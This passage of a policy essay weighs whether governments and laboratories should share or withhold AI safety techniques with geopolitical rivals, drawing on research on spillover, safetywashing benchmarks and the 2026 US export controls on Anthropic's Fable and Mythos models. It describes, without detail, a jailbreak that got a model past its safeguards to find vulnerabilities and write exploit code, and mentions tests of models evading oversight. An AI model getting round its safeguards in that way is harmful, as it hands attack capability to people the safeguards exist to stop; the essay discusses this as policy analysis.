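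An official could extend Aschenbrenner's proposal to safety research. China might accept inspections or agree to report accidents in return for a good method of detecting deception in AI systems, but the United States cannot bargain with a method it has already posted online. This argument is again a reconstruction, since Aschenbrenner proposed offering the benefits of AI in general.

A safety technique is hard to bargain with. A buyer has trouble judging a method without seeing it, and once it has seen the method, it has less reason to offer anything for it. Refusing to deal also hurts the seller, which stays exposed to accidents in China that the technique could have prevented. Chinese negotiators would know this and could wait. Aschenbrenner's plan adds a timing problem, because the deal comes after the race is decided, and China would lack the technique during the period when he expected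 the greatest risks. Trading works better for knowledge that mostly benefits the receiver, such as a way to make models cheaper to run.

### Alignment and censorship

A rival government could also use alignment methods for censorship. Aschenbrenner, who defends the research, concedes in a note that "alignment techniques can be misused". Elsewhere he describes a dictator whose robot soldiers and police obey perfectly, making coups and uprisings impossible. He does not present this as a misuse of alignment, though a reader could easily see it as one.

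The White House already treats censorship as a kind of alignment. The Action Plan tells the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Interpretability could also help governments censor models. Aschenbrenner mentions a method that found where a model stored the Eiffel Tower's location and changed it to Rome. The Federation hopes that better interpretability will let developers correct outdated facts, or remove dangerous ones, with fewer side effects. A government could use the same kind of edit to remove a massacre from a model's account of history.

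This argument for secrecy depends less than the others on who is ahead, and it would hold even without an arms race. But the order to test Chinese models presupposes that their developers can already make them follow the party line, and RLHF has been public for years. Withholding a new method would therefore deny a censor only the improvement over the methods it already has. Anyone who wants to withhold a particular technique would have to show that this improvement matters more than the accidents that publishing the technique would prevent.

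### Critics of the language of racing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of a real AI race and of merely talking about one. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and governance, and that the risk of conflict would rise. They also discussed how researchers should respond and looked for descriptions of the goal that would encourage collaboration. Talk of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because a government that believes it is in a race will act as if it is. A 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs* went further, arguing that falling behind was less of a danger to each country than the perception of a race, which would lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI.

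Later critics asked who gains from the story. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes one who calls the US–China race for dominance largely "a fiction". This critic says that the people promoting the strong version are almost all in the West, and that many of them profit from it through investments or looser rules. The race that does exist is mainly between American companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that major AI companies had adopted the language of national security in their submissions on the Action Plan. Once officials equate leading in AI with national security, they treat a debate about a particular rule as a question of national survival, and almost any regulation looks reckless.

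*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the hostile world he says he is describing. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied how governments dealt with threats to human survival in the twentieth century. Sears argued that governments often failed to remove these threats because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than dangers to humanity as a whole.

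The critics have to explain why American leaders of both parties seem to believe they are in an AI race with China. Axios reporters, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, said that senior Biden administration officials privately judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from winning. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme to build AGI, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who collect these examples, still do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence. Two of them had already argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that, despite the talk, no race to AGI was yet under way. That leaves room to avoid one, although Aschenbrenner expected China to join in once it saw what AGI could do.

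Most of these critics object to a race for more powerful AI, and someone campaigning for interpretability funding could agree with all of them. Their objection also applies to safety research when officials who think in terms of a race count everything a rival learns as a loss. Those officials see what the country gives up by publishing a technique but overlook what it gains when the rival has fewer accidents.

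### Whether the framing wins money

Campaigners can defend the competitiveness framing on practical grounds by arguing that officials who will not pay for safety research for other reasons may pay for it to beat China. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that it had been hard to persuade most policymakers and companies of anything but a laissez-faire approach, so Anthropic and others had concentrated on modest measures such as transparency laws and chip controls. He now thought these were "not enough".

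The Action Plan included interpretability, as the campaigners wanted, along with control and robustness, and the White House gave the same military reason they had. It is unclear whether their submissions caused this. By the Federation's own account, federal research plans in 2019 and 2023 had already listed much the same problems, and the National Security Commission had recommended spending on interpretability in 2021. Policymakers had heard the security argument for years but made little progress.

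Funding is a better test of the government's commitment, and the early signs were mixed. Writing for the Federation, Stephenson, Langevin and colleagues (2025) welcomed the new attention to interpretability in *What’s Progress and What’s Not in the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*. But they warned that the plan would remain "aspirational" without funding, staff and deadlines, and noted that the administration was cutting budgets and personnel across the government. They wanted the research to produce open resources, shared benchmarks and a public repository of techniques.

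Those requests could conflict with the argument that got the campaigners a hearing. An agency that funds interpretability research to give American forces an edge has a reason to ask who else will read the results. The Federation can answer that open research moves faster, as Bau and colleagues did, citing the work on DeepSeek's model. But a programme manager whose job is to keep the army ahead may well prefer slower research that China cannot read.

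## The case for sharing some techniques and holding back others

Safety research ranges from an agreed definition of an "AI incident" to training methods that make a model far more useful to its owner. Some researchers therefore want governments and laboratories to decide case by case, sharing techniques that would give a rival little extra power and holding back the rest. Most of the expert statements on sharing already lean this way, since they make exceptions for sensitive details. The position works only if techniques differ in how much power they would give a rival, and if someone can judge this before publication.

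### Four risks and four areas of research

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed attempt to sort safety research by its risks. They listed four things a government might fear if its scientists worked with a rival's. The work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, which is a loss to a country that hoped to have those capabilities to itself. It might help the rival in particular, through the results or through knowledge and computing power gained along the way. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the country's infrastructure, which researchers need to know a lot about to estimate how badly an AI-assisted cyberattack could damage it. And the rival might use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides will run.

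They then rated four areas of research against each risk. The first was verification, which means checking claims about an AI system or its hardware. They rated it minimal on both capability risks because it mostly confirms what someone has already said. Confirming that a model was trained on a dataset the developer has named tells an inspector little beyond whether that claim is true, whereas working out the training data from scratch could reveal a great deal. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. There are exceptions, such as a mathematical proof that might reveal properties of a model its developer did not know about.

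Verification was rated slightly worse on the risks of exposing secrets and enabling sabotage, at minimal to moderate. Inspectors in a data centre would see its security systems, and a country that helped design a measuring device could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, so here publication itself protects against a rival's tampering.

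Protocols were the only area they rated minimal on all four risks. These are written procedures and standards, such as a company's rules for what to do when a model becomes dangerous, or a common format for reporting incidents. Protocols mostly contain what every side already knows, so little can leak. The main danger is political, because governments and companies sometimes bend international standards to their advantage.

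Shared infrastructure did worst, because a computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments can also train other models, and connecting it to national systems may reveal how those systems work. Evaluations did a little better, but testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons takes expertise that governments guard closely. Testers also need ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these can become product features. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved models' results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

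Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour verification and protocols, though they do not tell governments to avoid the other two areas. Their four areas do not include the most disputed techniques, alignment training and interpretability. They also did not study what cooperation in each area would achieve, so in the condition for publishing given earlier, Δp × H > L + M, they estimate the losses on the right but not the benefit on the left. Protocols look safe because they contain little that is new, which may also limit how many accidents they prevent. But a shared standard could do more than a new technique where developers already have good methods and do not use them, as the 2026 Singapore Consensus says of many recent incidents.

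### Advice to governments

Karson Elmgren took a more cautious position in the RAND commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025). He wanted American and Chinese experts to meet regularly, since cooperation in a later emergency might depend on their knowing each other. But he thought they should mostly avoid technical matters and discuss risk management, thresholds for dangerous behaviour and the reporting of accidents. The United States could learn from China about reporting, since all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some kind of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how to do it.

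Elmgren worried that even some of these conversations could backfire. Sharing "seatbelts and brakes" might help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously", for instance by putting somewhat safer but still unreliable AI into weapons. He saw some truth in the objection that China's researchers will find the same techniques sooner or later, but replied that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. The strength of that reply depends on how the leading country uses those months.

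Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, had been more willing to discuss technical work. (Track IIs are informal meetings between private experts from different countries, here China and the United States.) They named three kinds of technique that should add little to a system's usefulness: keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other, keeping a system from seeking power, and detecting abnormal behavior. A system that avoids gaining power might even be less useful for some tasks.

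Guest and Williams also divided evaluations by the ability being tested. Testers often push a model to show that ability, so explaining how to test for bioweapons knowledge partly explains how to bring it out. They thought it safer to share tests of whether a model can evade human oversight, because it is hard to see how a rival would use that ability against another country. They admitted that these tests might still help people build better AI agents. A similar concern now applies to their first category, since methods that stop agents from interfering with each other would help any company that runs agents in teams.

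*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) advises the British and American AI safety institutes on what to share with the international network of such institutes they had joined. China was not a member, so the main worry was that information would leak. The paper proposes that the institutes share information with the network by default unless it includes a company's sensitive property or could, if leaked, advance capabilities or threaten national security. They should keep back information of either kind for now, or perhaps give it to a single trusted ally, and decide unclear cases individually.

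Thurnherr classed incident definitions, evaluation standards and lessons about running an institute as information to share by default. Model weights and unreleased models were for trusted partners only, and it was unclear whether to share detailed evaluation methods and early research results. An institute's pre-release test results were for trusted partners until the model's release, after which they also became an unclear case. Waiting can therefore sometimes make a sensitive document easier to share.

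Bucknall and colleagues consider infrastructure the riskiest area to share, while Thurnherr, who was one of those colleagues, would share it by default. Thurnherr uses the term more narrowly, to mean evaluation software such as Inspect, a British tool that Bucknall and colleagues also consider low-risk. Their category includes whole computing clusters. A government that restricted all "infrastructure" or "evaluations" would restrict a lot of harmless work.

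### How safety research makes models more capable

All these schemes are responses to capability spillover, which can happen in several ways. With RLHF it is immediate, because the same training makes a model both safer and more useful, and a laboratory cannot publish a method for one without the other. Guest and Williams separate techniques that make a system easier to steer from those that make it fundamentally more capable. This distinction may not reassure defence officials, since an army gains from either kind of technique.

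Interpretability research can also advance AI capabilities, though later and less directly. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the influence of this work on later model designs. In December 2022, other researchers published a design called H3 and credited the work on induction heads as an inspiration. H3 was meant to replace attention, the mechanism by which a model compares each word with the others in a text. For a text of n words, the computation attention requires grows with n², while H3's grows with n log n. Ignoring constant factors, a text of 100,000 words would take 10 billion steps with attention and fewer than 2 million with H3. A later design,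 Hyena, built on H3 and also drew on the induction-heads paper.

As Elmgren points out in the RAND commentary, models that need less compute are easier to build for developers with few chips, including Chinese companies under American export controls. An interpretability paper that helps reduce compute could therefore slightly weaken those controls, and the reduction itself would not make models safer.

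Evaluations can become training targets. A developer with a good test of hacking skill can train a model until it passes. Something like this happened to GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Its creators hoped it would help researchers study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Developers now mostly quote GPQA scores to show how capable their models are, and a safety audit from July 2026 used it to measure general capability. Even research that only forecasts AI progress can guide AI development. In *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security, one respondent feared that studying when new abilities emerge would help developers produce them.

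### Attempts to measure the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked how far common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to mean 0 and variance 1, which gave a matrix B with a row for each model and a column for each test. Then they found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

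(B · PC₁)ᵢ.

For the chat models, this one number captured about 71 percent of the variation across all 12 tests. The final step was to check whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and anything below 40 percent counted as low. Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with each other.

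| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| RMS calibration error | Stating confidence that matches accuracy | 20.1% |
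| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for bioweapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

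The choice of measure mattered a great deal. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If C is the model's stated confidence and P the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of

(P − C)² + P(1 − P).

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is always 95 percent sure and right 95 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 percent sure and right 60 percent of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24. Among chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that uses only the first term. A reviewer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same research depending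 on which measure they used.

Ren and colleagues found that people's intuitions were a poor guide to which benchmarks were independent of capability. Their correlations show that more capable models do better on TruthfulQA, but not whether work on truthfulness makes models more capable. Measuring that spillover would require applying a technique to one model and testing its capabilities before and after. The study also skipped interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks.

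The correlations do help in estimating how much safety a rival would gain from a published technique. If truthfulness improves as models grow, Chinese laboratories will get much of it without American help. Resistance to jailbreaks and sycophancy did not improve with capability, so a published method for improving either could give a rival some safety it would otherwise lack.

Newer results are more mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best-rated models but also among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet was highly rated and scored much better on safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared safety benchmarks for AI agents across 18 models and found a typical correlation of 0.22 between two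 benchmarks, too low to infer a single underlying quality called safety. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in a smaller panel of models disappeared in the full panel. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covered 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same capability mostly agreed about which models were best, whereas tests of the same safety property often did not. The safety tests could still be good, since a word like "honesty" may cover several separate things.

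Officials therefore have no agreed scale for placing a technique between safety and capability. The most encouraging evidence for those who want to sort techniques this way comes from *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents. Training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than one would expect from greater capability alone. At least some techniques seem to add safety beyond what comes with a more capable model, and a country could share these while giving up the least advantage over its rivals.

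### The dispute over publishing interpretability

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) opened an argument among alignment researchers that is still the most detailed discussion of whether to publish research on a single technique. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the steps by which a network computes its answers. Hobbhahn and Chan thought publication was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. Most past gains in capability had come from broad insights and trial and error, and interpretability had contributed to very few of them. But they suspected this was because interpretability was not yet good enough to be useful for anything. Better tools would probably help with both safety and building stronger models. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier work to a few trusted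 people and organisations first.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, wanted a large, open field and thought "do no harm" was too high a standard. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. Nate Soares of MIRI said that if he had "magic coordination powers" he would create a large community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to build stronger AI.

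In the comments, one reader argued for publishing because far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so one more paper makes a bigger difference to the smaller field. Another replied that trying to sort safe research from dangerous research was hopeless because "it's all one tech tree". On this view, knowledge of neural networks can't be split into a safe branch and a dangerous one, just as quantum mechanics can't be split into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs. Understanding a network helps people control it about as much as it helps them improve it, and often they wouldn't learn which use was bigger until years after publication. If that is right, research with low spillover also does little for safety.

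The commenters also disagreed about what success would look like. Someone who expects a single great insight can imagine a small group keeping it secret without much loss, while someone who expects progress to come from good software will want thousands of people to use it, complain about it and fix it. One commenter quoted the writer 1a3orn, who would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in return for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

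The H3 example is disputed. A commenter on the *Interpretability externalities case study* knew of no gain from interpretability that had lasted as models grew, and thought H3 should not change anyone's mind. But in December 2023 two researchers, one of whom had co-written H3, published Mamba, which built on H3's design. IBM and Nvidia have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. The paper on induction heads was one influence among many, and crediting these models to it would overstate its role, but anyone who judged the spillover in mid-2023 would have missed part of it.

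The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts sees more spillover than that commenter did, partly because he defines interpretability more broadly. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he includes informal studies of how attention behaves and says they have led to many fundamental improvements in models. He means this as a defence of the field, but a security official could see it as a reason to restrict the work.

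### Five techniques and three questions

A laboratory deciding whether to share a technique can ask whether the technique makes models more capable, whether disclosure makes it less effective, and whether other people are better off if a rival uses it. The answers below are judgements, and someone with a different view of the rival would change some of them.

| Technique | Does it raise capability? | Does disclosure weaken it? | Does a rival's use of it help others? |
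|---|---|---|---|
| A better way of training on human feedback | Yes, at once | No | Partly: fewer accidents, but also a more obedient tool |
| A finding about how models recall earlier text | Perhaps, years later | No | Only if someone builds a safety tool on it |
| A test of hacking skill, with methods for drawing out a model's best performance | Yes, if developers train on it | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, if the rival then holds back a dangerous model |
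| The exact settings of a jailbreak filter in use | Hardly | Yes | Hardly: the rival needs the method, not these settings |
| A way to check how much computing power a training run used | Hardly | No, if the method is sound | Yes: it lets each side trust the other's promises |

It is easy to publish the computing check and withhold the filter settings. For the hacking test, a laboratory can separate the parts of the work, publishing what the test covers and how its models performed but giving the questions and the methods for drawing out performance only to vetted testers. It can treat the filter the same way, keeping only the current settings private. Dividing techniques like this works better than ranking them whole, because auditors and rivals often need different parts.

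This approach does not help with the first two rows. The part of a training method that makes models safer also makes them more useful. Deciding whether to publish such a method requires comparing the capability gain with the harm from accidents abroad, and guessing what the rival's government wants. Nobody knows yet how much the finding about recall improves capability. People argue most about these two kinds of research.

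### Who would do the sorting

Suppose 100 safety papers are ready for publication and 10 of them would do harm by strengthening a rival. Reviewers hold back 7 of those 10, but they also wrongly hold back 18 of the 90 harmless papers. Let D be the damage from publishing a harmful paper and B the benefit from publishing a harmless one. Compared with publishing everything, reviewing avoids 7D and loses 18B, so it is better if D is more than about 2.6 times B. Compared with publishing nothing, reviewing gains 72B from the harmless papers let through and loses 3D from the harmful ones missed, so it is better if D is less than 24 times B. Between those values, reviewing is better than publishing everything or publishing nothing.

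If the reviewers cannot tell the papers apart and stop a fifth of each kind, sorting beats publishing everything only when D is more than 9 times B, and beats publishing nothing only when D is less than 9 times B. It therefore never beats both. More generally, sorting can beat both only if reviewers are more likely to stop a harmful paper than a harmless one. The better they are at telling the two apart, the wider the range of ratios of D to B for which sorting is the best policy.

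There is not much evidence that reviewers are good at judging which techniques are safe to share. Ren and colleagues found verbal arguments unreliable even for benchmarks that anyone could test. Spillovers like H3's take years to appear, so reviewers would learn slowly from their mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan add that a few publications probably have most of the impact, whether good or bad. Approving many harmless papers would therefore teach a reviewer little about how to recognize a rare harmful one. Some cases are easy, though. Model weights are clearly more sensitive than a definition of an incident. Sorting may be worth doing in such clear cases even if reviewers can't reliably judge the others.

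Each possible reviewer also has its own interests. Researchers want credit for their papers. Their employer wants to keep secret whatever helps its products, and may cite national security as the reason. Government reviewers would understand security better than either, but few could predict how a new result will affect model design, and they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for an accident that publishing a method would have prevented. A trusted network of researchers would have the expertise, but when the commenter who proposed one under Hobbhahn and Chan's post was asked how it would work across organisations, they said they mostly meant keeping findings inside a single research group.

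American export law makes a trusted network harder to run. If a company shares a method only with chosen colleagues, the method falls under the regulations, and explaining it to a foreign member counts as an export. This matters because, according to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more papers together in the field than researchers from any other two countries.

Laboratories have a reason to withhold techniques they are unsure about, because they can publish a secret technique later but cannot take back a published one. While a technique is withheld, however, outsiders cannot use it or find its flaws, and the laboratory has little reason to reconsider its decision. The laboratory could set a date on which it will publish the paper unless someone gives a new reason to withhold it. Because so many techniques are hard to classify, a default rule like this may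 affect how much research becomes public more than the criteria for judging risk do. Two agencies using the same list of risks could release very different amounts of research if one requires evidence of danger before withholding a paper and the other requires evidence of safety before releasing it. Officials who think of safety research as an advantage over China are likely to require evidence of safety.

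## What governments have restricted so far

The main American and Chinese restrictions of 2025 and 2026 apply to AI models or to trade in AI generally, and do not single out alignment or interpretability research. But foreign researchers who need a restricted model to study its safety lose access like all other foreigners, and some of the rules are broad enough to cover unpublished safety methods.

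### The order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to show powerful models to the government before releasing them. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in a programme for defending software against attack.

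Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the next day or so as a scramble, in which Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the Treasury secretary. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

It was an "is informed" letter, so it took effect at once. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in NewsTimes, 2026). Under the deemed-export rules, this included foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the letter the first export control on specific AI models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users'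 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Opponents organised quickly, and a group called AI Village helped draft an open letter against the order, dated June 14. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, AI Village accepted that states may regulate their companies but wanted a more transparent process. R Street, a think tank, doubted that the order could achieve even its own aims. People can sign up for a cloud service with an email address, disguise their location cheaply, and forward its answers to anyone.

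Lutnick partly eased the restrictions on June 26. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his second letter, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter applied only to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, so that model came back first, for vetted users. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

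### A dispute about one bypass

The letter did not say what the danger was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, said officials had described a jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later said the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

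Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight succeeded. If this test was fair, the bypass gave foreigners nothing they could not already get from other models, including a Chinese one.

Officials could still have had reason to worry. Since the two models are the same underneath, only safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered better at attacking software than all but the most skilled people. A small flaw in the safeguards might have meant there were larger ones. Anthropic answered that it had designed them to fail in small ways. Its classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for dangerous requests, also block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past a classifier but unlock only these harmless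 requests, and the company said this was the case with the Amazon finding. Thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not produced a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, although the company expected someone to find one eventually.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the government's account a month later. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through a review with other departments, which he said the law did not require.

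While the models were off, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the order look excessive, but the only public account of CAISI's conclusions comes from the company.

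### Doubts about the legal basis

The Harvard Law Review essay, which argued that using a hosted model is probably not an export, also found that the letter did not match the rule it cited. The rule covers military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner and did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on June 23.

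Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

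Commerce had a second basis, a section of the 2018 export-control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Rozenshtein thought this authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item, but the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. Sanctions law would have been no easier to use. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has exempted "informational materials" from sanctions, and according to the Harvard essay, a model's answers arguably qualify.

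These objections mostly protect customers. The Harvard essay makes an exception for Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, as interpretability researchers do. A court could therefore throw out the order as it applies to hundreds of millions of users and still let the government require licences for foreign researchers who study a model's internal workings.

### Foreign safety researchers and outside testers

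The June letters restricted access to models, not safety techniques. Foreign employees of Anthropic lost access to Mythos for two weeks and, under the wording of the second letter, could not use Fable until the controls ended on June 30. They could apparently still read a description of the classifiers and discuss it with colleagues. Commerce did not tell anyone to drop a line of research, whereas the National Security Agency did when it asked for a pause in cryptography work.

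Anthropic did not say in its statements of June 12 and June 30 how many safety researchers the order affected, or mention any project that stopped. The company finished a new classifier during the shutdown, so at least some safety work continued. But anyone improving a safeguard has to attack it repeatedly to see what gets through, and for those weeks foreign researchers could not legally do this with the two models whose safeguards were in question. The harm was probably small because the order was short. A permanent order would do more harm to laboratories that recruit many of their researchers abroad.

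Outside testers had the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but its staff are foreign persons under American law, and Commerce approved only American organisations on June 26. Unless the British testers had an unannounced licence, they had to wait until the end of the month to check whether the repaired safeguards worked. Britain is a close ally, and its testers were looking for the kind of flaw that had alarmed the American government.

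The episode also changed who hears about safety problems first. Anthropic promised to show the government its models and new safeguards before major releases, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to share its threat-intelligence reports before publishing them. These commitments don't give officials a veto, but an official who reads a report early could ask the company to leave something out, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

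At the same time, the company began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. Posting a jailbreak online makes it more severe by the last criterion, which is a sensible reason to keep a new one quiet until the developer has fixed it.

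### The evaluation framework that nobody published

The framework that Trump ordered on June 2 was meant to make such letters unnecessary. Under it, developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on which trusted partners would get it early. Before the framework was ready, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, Mayer Brown reports. The developer announced the limited launch on the same day as Lutnick's second letter.

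By mid-October the administration had a framework but had not released it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system and says the public could not find out which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters most for safety testing, because a ban on sharing might prevent British testers from examining the next Fable before its release.

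The framework is nominally voluntary, but according to S&P Global, Kessler warned at the House hearing that BIS could restrict models whose developers ignore the process in the executive order. Outsiders cannot tell how much a developer has to do to satisfy that process.

Governments have reasonable grounds for keeping parts of an evaluation framework secret. Developers could train on any test questions it contains. Foreign intelligence services would be interested in a list of the hacking skills that worry American agencies. Companies could game even a simple threshold by training a model just below it. Companies may also have shared some of the material in confidence.

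However, most of these reasons apply to the tests themselves and to what companies disclosed, and much less to the rules about which models are covered, who decides and how a developer can appeal. The administration could publish the rules and keep the test questions secret, following Thurnherr's division between evaluation standards and detailed methods. Mayer Brown suggests something similar within export law, where BIS could publish a temporary control that specifies the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the limit.

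Keeping the whole framework secret prevents researchers from objecting that the thresholds are too high or that a test misses an obvious kind of attack. Rasser wants a statutory review agency whose findings allied governments would recognise, with theirs recognised in return, but those governments would find it hard to recognise a standard they are not allowed to read. Chinese developers also cannot copy a secret American test for dangerous capabilities, which an official might count as an advantage despite the risk of accidents abroad.

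Some members of Congress wanted the executive branch to announce its limits in other ways. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

### China's draft list

On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The ministries gave the public until November 15 to comment. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register certain exports in advance, such as selling a listed technology to a foreigner, licensing it for use abroad, or giving a foreign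 party control of its owner.

The state news agency's report, by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, gives two of the AI items. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and would require a licence for AI-assisted methods of finding software vulnerabilities. Other items concern the models themselves. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese current-affairs magazine, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if any one of these is true:

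- training took at least 10^26 computing operations, about the same line as the American entry for model weights
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world

ERNIE 5.0, a closed model, is over the parameter limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is under it, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten. It would still be exempt because DeepSeek has released the weights, and the draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that future open releases would get an automatic licence. So would joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through a website, an app or an API.

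No item in these accounts names alignment, interpretability or evaluations. A safety method could still fall under a broader item. If a Chinese company developed a better way of training on human feedback for a large closed model and kept it private, officials could reasonably call it part of that model's core technology. The items on AI agents come closer to safety research, because they partly measure reliability. One of them applies to planning technology that breaks a task into at least 20 steps and completes at least 90 percent of the steps. If an agent had to get all 20 right, with no second attempts and independent failures, it would finish the whole task with probability

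0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

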